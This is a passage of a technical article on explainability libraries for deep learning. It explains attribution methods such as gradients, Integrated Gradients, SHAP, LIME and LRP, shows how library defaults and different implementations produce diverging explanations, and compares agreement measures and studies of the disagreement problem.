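# How Reliable Are Open-Source Explainability Libraries for Deep Learning, and How Do Their Default Settings Shape Explanations?

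## What explainability libraries compute and where their settings enter

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which are set by training on examples. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review, into numbers, typically one score per class. Nobody can tell from reading the weights why a particular photograph received a high score for "dog". Explainability libraries are software packages that partly explain such outputs. Given a network and an input, a library computes a score, called an attribution, for how much each input feature contributed to one output of the network. For images, the library or its user usually turns the attributions into a saliency map, a picture with one value per pixel or region.

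The output under explanation is always a single number, the target output. An image classifier normally computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$ and then passes the scores through the softmax function, which converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Either number can serve as the target output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction, relative to a baseline, which is a reference input that represents absent features, such as a black image. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate a contribution. Each attribution method has its own formula for that, and nearly every formula has settings. When the user doesn't set a value, the library supplies a default.

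### The basic methods

The simplest method is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers. If a class score were linear in the pixels, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

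$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes all the weights. A colour image has three weights per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. The resulting map shows which pixels need the smallest change to move the score the most. It measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which differs from how much each pixel contributed to the score.

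Input times gradient is a first attempt at contribution. It multiplies each feature by its gradient:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what feature $i$ contributes to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If 0 encodes black, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background leaves the ball blank.

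Both methods also fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ it has already levelled off, so the gradient is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

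$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

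Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all $M$ features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \, \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr)$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but they can differ from Integrated Gradients. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective", which seems right because nothing in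 the function makes one result more correct than the other.

Most networks cannot run with features missing, so $v(S)$ cannot be computed by simply leaving out the features that are not in $S$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values by taking $v(S)$ to be the model's expected output given the features in $S$. In practice, SHAP fills in the absent features with values from a sample of data rows called the background set, which amounts to assuming that the features are independent. The number of subsets is also an obstacle, because it doubles with each added feature and reaches 32,768 with 15 features.

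LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a year earlier, avoids the enumeration by sampling. For an image it works as follows. An algorithm cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. LIME then greys out random subsets of them, runs the classifier on every altered copy, and fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from the list of patches still present. The fit minimises

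$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \bigl( f(z) - g(z') \bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left( -\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ its list of present and absent patches, and $D$ a distance. The kernel $\pi_x$ gives copies close to the original more weight, and $\Omega$ limits the number of patches in the explanation. The weights of $g$ are the attributions.

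Kernel SHAP is the same kind of regression with a different kernel. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's kernel, loss and penalty are heuristic choices, and they proved that dropping the penalty and using the weights

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|} \, |z'| \, (M - |z'|)}$$

makes the regression return Shapley values, where $|z'|$ counts the features present. Subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full dominate. With 15 features, a subset of one has weight 1/15 and a subset of seven has weight 1/25,740. LIME does the opposite with nearly empty copies, which lie far from the original and so count for little.

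Grad-CAM works at the level of a convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small images called feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$ and use the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \right)$$

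The ReLU discards everything that counts against the class. The map has the same resolution as the layer, which is 14 by 14 cells for the last convolutional layer of the widely used VGG network, so software has to enlarge it before laying it over a photograph.

SmoothGrad is an addition to other methods. Gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. They therefore add random noise to the input $n$ times and average the maps:

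$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values looked best by eye, and that the best level depends on the image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes another route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed to break a classifier's decision down into the contributions of single pixels. LRP starts with the target output as the total "relevance" and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the guiding principle as conservation: the relevance in every layer sums to the class score. A rule governs each redistribution.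 The ε-rule, in the form that *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies to tissue images, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\bigr)} \, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ feeds into neuron $j$ of the next layer. Each neuron passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received. A positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction from exploding when the sum is close to zero, at the price of exact conservation. Other rules exist for other layers. DeepLIFT is a near relative that compares every neuron's activation with its activation at a baseline. According to Lundberg and Lee, LRP amounts to DeepLIFT with all those reference activations set to zero.

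Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, distinguishes two groups of explanation methods by what a library must do to implement them. Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the network's outputs or gradients, so a library can call the network repeatedly without handling its individual layers. LRP and related methods replace the backward pass, so a library has to identify each layer and assign it a rule.

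### One call as a chain of choices

The README of Captum, an explainability library for PyTorch, contains an example small enough to check by hand. The network has three inputs, one hidden layer of three ReLU units and two outputs. The user calls Integrated Gradients to explain the first output, with an all-zero baseline. For the first of two random inputs, the attributions are −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067, which sum to −3.1486. By completeness, this sum should equal the target output minus the output at the baseline. The baseline output is 1, so the target output must be −2.1486. Captum also reports a "convergence delta", the amount by which the attributions miss completeness, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ here.

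The network is small enough to solve by hand from the printed weights. For this input, only one hidden unit is active, and the target output reduces to $1 - 2x_1 - 3x_2 - 4x_3$. The gradient is therefore (−2, −3, −4), and a gradient map would rank the third feature first. Integrated Gradients instead ranks the second feature first, because its value in this input is about twice that of the third.

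The user in this example set the target and the baseline but left the number of integration steps at its default. This does not harm the result because the hidden layer has no constant terms, so the same unit stays active along the whole path from zero and the gradient hardly varies. In a realistic network, units switch on and off along the path, so the number of steps matters. The README advises raising it when the convergence delta is large, but Captum returns the delta only if the user requests it.

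Making a saliency map for a photograph involves more decisions than this. The table lists the whole sequence and where each value usually comes from, judging by the example code in libraries and tutorials.

| Choice | What it settles | Where the value usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Target output | Which class, and whether before or after the softmax | The user names the class; the network's last layer settles the rest |
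| Method variant | For example the LRP rules, or the layer for Grad-CAM | The user names the method; a preset or the library's code often fixes the variant |
| Baseline | What replaces an absent feature | The user in careful code, otherwise the default |
| Numerical budget | Number of steps or samples, noise level | Mostly the default |
| Aggregation | How three colour scores become one pixel score | A plotting function or the user's own script |
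| Display | Treatment of signs, clipping of extremes, colours | Mostly the default of the plotting function |

The first row hides a trap. Simonyan and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues explain the raw class score. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a probability, and Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1. Calculus shows how the two targets differ:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

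The gradient of a class's probability includes the gradients of all the other classes' scores, and it shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain. Alber's code removes the softmax before computing anything. Captum's `target=0` selects the first entry of the network's output. Two users with identical weights can therefore make the same Captum call and explain different quantities, a probability if the network includes the softmax and a pre-softmax score if it doesn't.

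Method variants are easier to overlook because the function's name stays the same. Captum's DeepLIFT offers only one of that method's rules, Rescale. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) presents Zennit, a PyTorch library built around LRP. Zennit packages rules into presets, one of which, EpsilonGammaBox, assigns three different rules to three kinds of layer. Two reasonable versions of LIME also differ under the same name. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest straight-line (L2) distance for images and select patches with Lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero. Alber's short version uses cosine distance and ridge regression, which keeps every patch.

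Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) write in *Captum* that the baseline "needs to be carefully chosen by the user", while according to the library's README, a zero tensor can serve for many tasks. Alber ran Integrated Gradients on one photograph with black, grey and white baselines and obtained visibly different maps.

Published step counts for Integrated Gradients differ by almost two orders of magnitude, from 32 in Alber's code to 2,990 in a speed test by Kokhlikyan and colleagues. For LIME, Alber draws 1,000 samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues quote a running time for 5,000. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in SmoothGrad maps beyond 50 noisy copies, though they judged by eye. The Captum README includes an example with only four samples. It uses GradientShap, a relative of Integrated Gradients that draws its baselines and points on the path at random, and returns −0.1542,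 −1.6229 and −1.5835 for the same input and output as before. Chance accounts for only part of the difference from the earlier values, because GradientShap is a different method and adds noise to the input, but with four samples that part could be large.

Aggregation and display come after the method has finished. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, Integrated Gradients produces 150,528 scores, three for each of 50,176 pixels. Alber describes combining the three by adding them or taking a norm, whereas Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. A sum lets a positive score in the red channel cancel a negative one in the blue, which a norm or a largest absolute value does not. Display then requires mapping the combined scores to colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that without a cap on these values a map can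 come out almost entirely black. They set the cap at the 99th percentile, but many users never see such a cap as a setting.

### The libraries and what they share

At first, the inventors of attribution methods each released a package for their own method. Later libraries collected several methods in one package. *Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) presents one such library for TensorFlow. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) compares the PyTorch libraries and names Captum as the most widely used by downloads and GitHub stars, and Zennit as the usual choice for LRP. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) traces the dependencies between packages. Twelve libraries recur in this literature.

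| Library | What it covers | Framework | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Toolbox | Many LRP rules | Caffe; also Matlab and plain Python | Anders and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | The DeepLIFT method | Keras with TensorFlow | Alber |
| LIME | LIME for any classifier | None for the model; uses scikit-learn itself | Alber |
| SHAP | Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP and other approximations | None for Kernel SHAP | Lundberg and Lee |
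| iNNvestigate | Gradient methods, SmoothGrad, LRP, PatternNet | Keras with TensorFlow | Alber |
| tf-explain | Attribution methods that Quantus reuses | TensorFlow | Peter and colleagues |
| Alibi | A general collection of explanation algorithms | Insufficient PyTorch support as of 2020 | Kokhlikyan and colleagues |
| Captum | More than 35 methods | PyTorch | Poupart |
| Zennit | LRP rules and presets, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | PyTorch | Anders and colleagues |
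| Xplique | More than 14 attribution methods, plus metrics | TensorFlow; interfaces to PyTorch and scikit-learn | Fel and colleagues |
| Quantus | 36 evaluation metrics and 26 reused attribution methods | PyTorch or TensorFlow | Peter and colleagues |
| Inseq | Attribution for text-generating models | PyTorch | Poupart |

The frameworks listed in the table limit a user's options more than the choice of method does. Someone who wants LRP for a PyTorch network will probably end up using Zennit and its presets because, according to Anders and colleagues, Captum requires a lot of extra work for anything beyond the simplest rules. Captum competes with their own library, but its general design does make layer-by-layer rules awkward.

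Maintenance matters because an unmaintained library eventually stops running on current frameworks, and because maintainers can change defaults between versions. Captum is still maintained. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, release 0.8.0 improved the feature attribution methods, including attribution for language model prompts, and announced the end of Captum Insights, its interactive viewer, which the developers removed in February 2026. By July 2026, Captum's installation page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, listed Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 as minimum versions. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the Zennit paper, appeared in January. Peter and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025 and found that Quantus was last updated in July of that year. Their table of dates omits SHAP, LIME, Alibi, iNNvestigate,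 tf-explain, Xplique and Inseq, so users of those libraries would need to check the release histories themselves.

Some of the twelve libraries reuse attribution code from others. Quantus takes all 26 of its attribution methods from Captum, Zennit and tf-explain, and Inseq applies Captum's methods to text generation. Smaller packages for time series, such as heart recordings, also build on existing libraries. tsCaptum wraps Captum and groups time points into chunks to save computation. TSInterpret runs Integrated Gradients through Captum, and SIGN-XAI-2 extends Zennit. XTSC-Bench builds on both TSInterpret and Quantus, so it sits two layers above Captum.

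A default in Captum can therefore affect people who never chose Captum, through the three or four libraries that wrap it, unless the wrapper sets its own value. If Quantus and tsCaptum return the same Integrated Gradients scores, the match may show only that both libraries ran Captum's code. Comparing TSInterpret with SIGN-XAI-2 does test two separate implementations, because TSInterpret uses Captum and SIGN-XAI-2 uses Zennit.

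## What it means for an explanation to be reproducible

Peter and colleagues compared attributions from Captum and Zennit on heart recordings. Integrated Gradients gave noticeably different attributions in the two libraries, while the four other methods they tested matched. Calling Integrated Gradients "not reproducible" could still mislead readers, because the term can refer to four different comparisons.

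| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Only the run | Code, settings, network, input |
| Cross-library reproducibility | The library | Method, settings, network, input |
| Agreement between methods | The method | Network, input |
| Stability under retraining | The network's weights | Method, settings, architecture, training data, input |

Each kind of disagreement also has different causes. If attributions change on a rerun, the method probably draws random samples, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do. If they change in another library, the two packages use different formulas or defaults, or one has a bug. Two methods can disagree even when both are implemented and used correctly. A retrained network is a different function, so its attributions may differ because it works differently.

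None of these comparisons measures faithfulness. Suppose a library returned the same bright disc in the centre of the picture for every network and every photograph. Its output would be identical on every run, a second library could reproduce it exactly, and retraining would not change it, yet the disc would contain no information about any network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, rule out such cases by requiring a method to give similar explanations for similar models and distinct explanations for distinct ones, and the disc fails the second requirement. They apply this test to each method before comparing methods with each other, because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

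*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) tested eight explanation methods on images of heart recordings from two visits several years apart, with different participants. Grad-CAM had a median faithfulness of 0.003 at both visits. The result replicated, but the maps contained almost no information about the model, probably because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid and the recording is a thin line.

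If software estimates Integrated Gradients from a few random points on the path, the attributions vary from run to run, but their average over many runs approaches the exact integral.

### Implementation invariance concerns networks, not libraries

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions for such networks. "Implementation" here means how a network computes a function, not the explanation software.

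Gradients satisfy the axiom because a derivative depends only on the function, and Integrated Gradients inherits this. LRP and DeepLIFT replace the gradient with larger, discrete steps from layer to layer, and the chain rule doesn't hold for those in general. A small example shows the effect. Take two networks with two inputs each:

$$A:\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad B:\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$$

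For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel values, networks A and B both compute $x_1 + x_2$. At the input (1, 1), both have an output of 2 and a gradient of (1, 1). LRP's ε-rule, with a negligible ε and the constant terms left out of the sums, still gives them different attributions. In network A, each hidden unit has the value 1, so each input gets an attribution of 1. In network B, the hidden units have the values 2 and 1, so the rule splits the relevance between them two to one, and the attributions are 4/3 and 2/3.

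Two libraries could both implement this rule correctly and give identical results on each network, even though the method breaks the axiom. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom, yet Captum and Zennit gave different results for it.

Researchers rarely test the axiom of implementation invariance. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and listed only two that tested it. They group implementation invariance and determinism under "consistency", which makes the two easy to confuse, but they keep both separate from correctness, their term for faithfulness.

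### Measuring how far two explanations agree

Whichever comparison someone makes, they need a number for the difference between two lists of attributions, $a$ and $b$. Let $T_k(a)$ be the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in $a$. Top-k feature agreement and Jaccard overlap are

$$\frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{|T_k(a) \cup T_k(b)|}$$

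Two explanations that share three of their top five features score 0.6 on feature agreement but 0.43 on Jaccard overlap, so scores from papers that use different metrics are not interchangeable. Sign agreement is calculated like feature agreement, but it counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations.

Spearman correlation compares whole rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ among $n$ features, and there are no ties, then

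$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Rank-biased overlap also compares rankings but gives more weight to the top:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1 - p) \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} \, \frac{|T_d(a) \cap T_d(b)|}{d}$$

The user chooses $p$ between 0 and 1, and a small $p$ gives nearly all the weight to the first few places. Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$, compares the values themselves and ignores their ranks.

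These measures can give opposite verdicts. Take the attributions (0.31, 0.30, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.30, 0.31).

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.028 |
| Feature agreement, top 1 | 0 |
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard overlap, top 2 | 0.33 |
| Feature and sign agreement, top 3 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | −1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 0.375 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 0.855 |

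(For rank-biased overlap, the two lists count as fully overlapping from third place on.) The distance between the two vectors is only about 5 per cent of the length of either, yet the top feature changes and the Spearman correlation takes its lowest possible value. A loan applicant who is told only the main reason for a refusal would get a different reason depending on which vector was used. The three features are best described as practically tied, but none of the measures shows this.

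If the first list is multiplied by 100, the Spearman correlation between the old and new lists is 1, but the Euclidean distance is about 51. Euclidean distance therefore suits reruns and cross-library tests, where both lists should be in the same units, but it makes little sense for comparing LIME weights with gradients.

The choice of measure also matters on real data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examines the influence of training data rather than input features, but it raises the same problem of comparing lists of weights. When the sample of 2,000 test prompts changed, 77 to 80 per cent of the 75 weights kept their sign, while the top-five lists shared two to four features (a Jaccard overlap of 0.25 to 0.67).

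### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) is the standard reference on agreement between explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed.

In the interviews, practitioners said they look for disagreement between explanations by checking whether the top features differ (21 of 25), whether a feature's sign flips (19), whether the order among the top features changes (18), and whether two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score, swap places (16). All but one thought that the values were not comparable across methods, so Krishna and colleagues left distances between values out of their six measures. Three of the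 measures are feature agreement, sign agreement and Spearman correlation. The other three are rank agreement, which counts a shared top feature only if it holds the same position in both lists; signed rank agreement, which also requires the same sign; and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The study then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, using enough samples that chance had little effect on the result.

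- **Tables.** On COMPAS, a dataset with seven features per criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative Spearman correlations for multiple defendants when explaining a small neural network. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.
- **Text.** For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. That measure is strict, and the gradient and input times gradient still shared 61 per cent of their top words.
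- **Images.** LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored superpixels, had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

The image results alone range from almost full agreement to none, so a single figure for how much methods disagree would mean little. In the tabular results, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Much of the disagreement among gradient methods therefore seems to reflect the difference between measuring sensitivity (the gradient and SmoothGrad) and measuring contribution (input times gradient and Integrated Gradients).

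In a separate online study, 25 participants from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they thought a pair disagreed, they could pick one explanation or neither. They picked Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time when it was an option, and input times gradient 7 per cent. Their reasons included a method's theory or recent publication (33 per cent), a better match with intuition (32 per cent) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). Choosing the explanation that best matches intuition is a poor way to discover that a model relies on something it shouldn't.

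Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 per cent of responses showed either an arbitrary heuristic or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This often-quoted figure comes from the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five gave no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### Why some disagreement is expected

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that many of these conflicts are not conflicts at all. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods share a baseline, a path from baseline to input, a way of altering inputs and a definition of an absent feature. They propose checking, in order, that both methods

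1. explain the same target output and score the same units, such as pixels or superpixels;
2. use the same baseline and treat absent features in the same way;
3. have small approximation errors, judged against a run with a higher budget.

A disagreement is substantive only if it passes all three checks. Krishna and colleagues handled the third check carefully, but their comparisons of gradients with Kernel SHAP cannot pass the second, because a plain gradient has no baseline.

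The reply is right about most reported disagreements but too strong as a general principle. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values follow different paths, but they give identical attributions from the same baseline when a function is a sum of functions of single features. Their different answers for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ therefore show that its inputs interact, whereas by the reply's standard the difference would reflect only the methods. This gives some support to *XALIGN* (2026), which treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

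The inference works only if both methods treat absent features the same way. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which two explanations disagree about a feature that enters the model linearly, with no interaction. They disagree only because the features depend on each other in the data and the explanations fill in missing values differently.

A practitioner who wants to know which features mattered most can receive two different lists from two functions in the same library. The functions may measure different kinds of importance, but their output rarely shows which kind.

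*EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for networks that process brain recordings, measures agreement between explanation methods by averaging the Spearman correlation over all pairs, and takes a high average as evidence of robustness. Adding a method closely related to one already in the set, such as SmoothGrad when the gradient is included, would tend to raise that average without adding much independent evidence.

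### The same method on a retrained network

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, kept the architecture and the training data fixed and changed details that should not matter, such as the random seed or the order of the training examples. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which of two networks it belonged to. If $M_{ab}$ is the classifier's accuracy for networks $a$ and $b$, and $\alpha$ is the number of pairs, their consistency score is

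$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{(a,b)} 2 \, |M_{ab} - 0.5|$$

Consistency is 1 when accuracy is one half, the level expected from guessing, and 0 when accuracy is perfect. For networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, consistency averaged 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. On handwritten digits, a small convolutional network scored 0.07 with SHAP, and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, scored 0.94.

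The consistency score of 33 per cent means that the classifier named the right network about 83 per cent of the time, though it is easy to misread as an overlap between saliency maps. The score is also extremely sensitive to small differences. If two networks had identical maps except for one corner pixel that was always slightly brighter for one of them, a classifier could separate them perfectly and consistency would be 0. The experiment shows that retraining changes the attributions in a way a classifier can recognise, but it doesn't show that a radiologist would see a different explanation.

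Watson and colleagues attribute the low scores to the networks rather than the explanation methods. Their evidence is consistent with this, since the middle layers of retrained digit networks differed considerably, although the final layers were similar. Training a support vector machine, by contrast, has essentially one best solution, so shuffling the data produces nearly the same function. The low scores do not count against implementation invariance, which requires identical explanations only for functionally equivalent networks, because the retrained networks were never functionally equivalent.

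Later work distinguishes more directly between retraining the network and rerunning the explainer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports on five equally accurate networks per university course, trained with different seeds. Attributions varied widely between the networks. They varied much less when only the explainer's seed changed, and for two courses hardly at all.

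In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP attributions across 24 tabular datasets, using only cases where all the models predicted the same label. Among pairs drawn from four tree-based models and a logistic regression, 35.4 per cent had a Spearman correlation below 0.5. In another comparison, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, lower than pairs of tree-based models (0.72) or linear models (0.83). Models that predict the same label can still give it different probabilities, so these comparisons don't test implementation invariance, which applies only to models with identical outputs for every input. As a control, Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost tree models on the same data with new seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000. This control is weaker than it looks, probably because XGBoost uses no randomness at its default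 settings and the new seeds changed nothing.

Coarser summaries of attributions can remain stable when a model is retrained. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks regions of an image by their attributions and correlates the rankings between models. With two common image architectures, most of these correlations remained highly stable across training seeds, even though attribution maps can vary between seeds.

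## The same method in different libraries

When two libraries explain the same trained network, differences between their attributions cannot come from retraining. Two correct implementations of the same formula, run with the same settings, should give attributions that differ only by rounding and small errors in approximating integrals.

### Integrated Gradients on heart recordings

Peter and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network that detects right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction. They used 3,316 recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs) with 12 channels, or leads, each. Half the recordings were from patients with the condition and half were healthy. The network reached a test accuracy of 96.98 per cent.

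They then computed Integrated Gradients in TSInterpret, which calls Captum, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which calls Zennit, using an all-zero baseline and 50 steps in both. Over 443 test recordings, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of attributions averaged −0.14 (median −0.17, standard deviation 0.11) and did not exceed 0.5 for any recording. The top 5 per cent of points had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.26.

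An overlap of 0.26 is low for two versions of one method, but it is about ten times the 0.026 expected from two random selections of 5 per cent. It means that the two lists share roughly 41 per cent of their points. The libraries therefore agreed on a fair number of the most important points but ranked the rest in nearly unrelated, slightly opposite orders.

In one recording that Peter and colleagues show, right bundle branch block appears as an M-shaped pattern in lead V1. Zennit's explanation highlights the M, but Captum's doesn't. A cardiologist who saw only Captum's explanation might conclude that the network had learned the wrong thing.

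The size of the test set does not match the stated 80/10/10 split of 3,316 recordings, which would leave about 332 for testing. The correlations are all so low that this hardly affects the result, but it would matter to anyone trying to repeat the experiment.

The four methods that matched exactly were:

- Saliency, which is the plain gradient;
- Deconvolution, which changes how the gradient passes back through ReLU units;
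- Occlusion, which covers one window of the input at a time;
- Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature or group of features at a time.

Of the four matches, the one for Feature Ablation must come from a pair other than Captum and Zennit, because SIGN-XAI-2 does not include that method. The pair is most likely Captum and time_interpret, a time-series library with its own version of Feature Ablation.

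The matches also required what Peter and colleagues call "matching parameters", which the defaults would not have provided. Captum's Saliency returns absolute values unless the user turns this off, while a plain gradient in Zennit keeps its sign. The defaults for Occlusion are nearly opposite, since Captum covers the window and records how much the output changes, while Zennit covers everything except the window and records the output that remains. The two approaches give different scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with zero as the fill value and a window of one feature. Covering either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Captum's approach scores both features 1. Leaving only one feature visible gives an output of 0 in both cases, so Zennit's approach scores both 0.

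Peter and colleagues stress that only five methods and one evaluation metric had more than one implementation, so they cannot tell how common such differences are. (The metric, ROC-AUC, gave consistent values in Quantus and time_interpret.) They also left out methods whose parameters or backends differed between libraries, which probably removed the methods whose results were most likely to differ. All the comparisons used one network and one dataset.

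### What could have caused the difference

Peter and colleagues report no cause. The libraries' code and documentation suggest three candidates, and everything below about which of them applies is inference.

The formula for Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient along the path by $x_i - x_i'$, the distance between input and baseline. Captum's source code does this by default, and the `multiply_by_inputs` setting can turn it off. Zennit's documentation describes the result of its Integrated Gradients class as "the path integral of the gradients" and doesn't mention the multiplication. This could mean that Zennit returns only the average gradient, but it could just as well describe the full formula, because a path integral in the strict sense includes the distance travelled.

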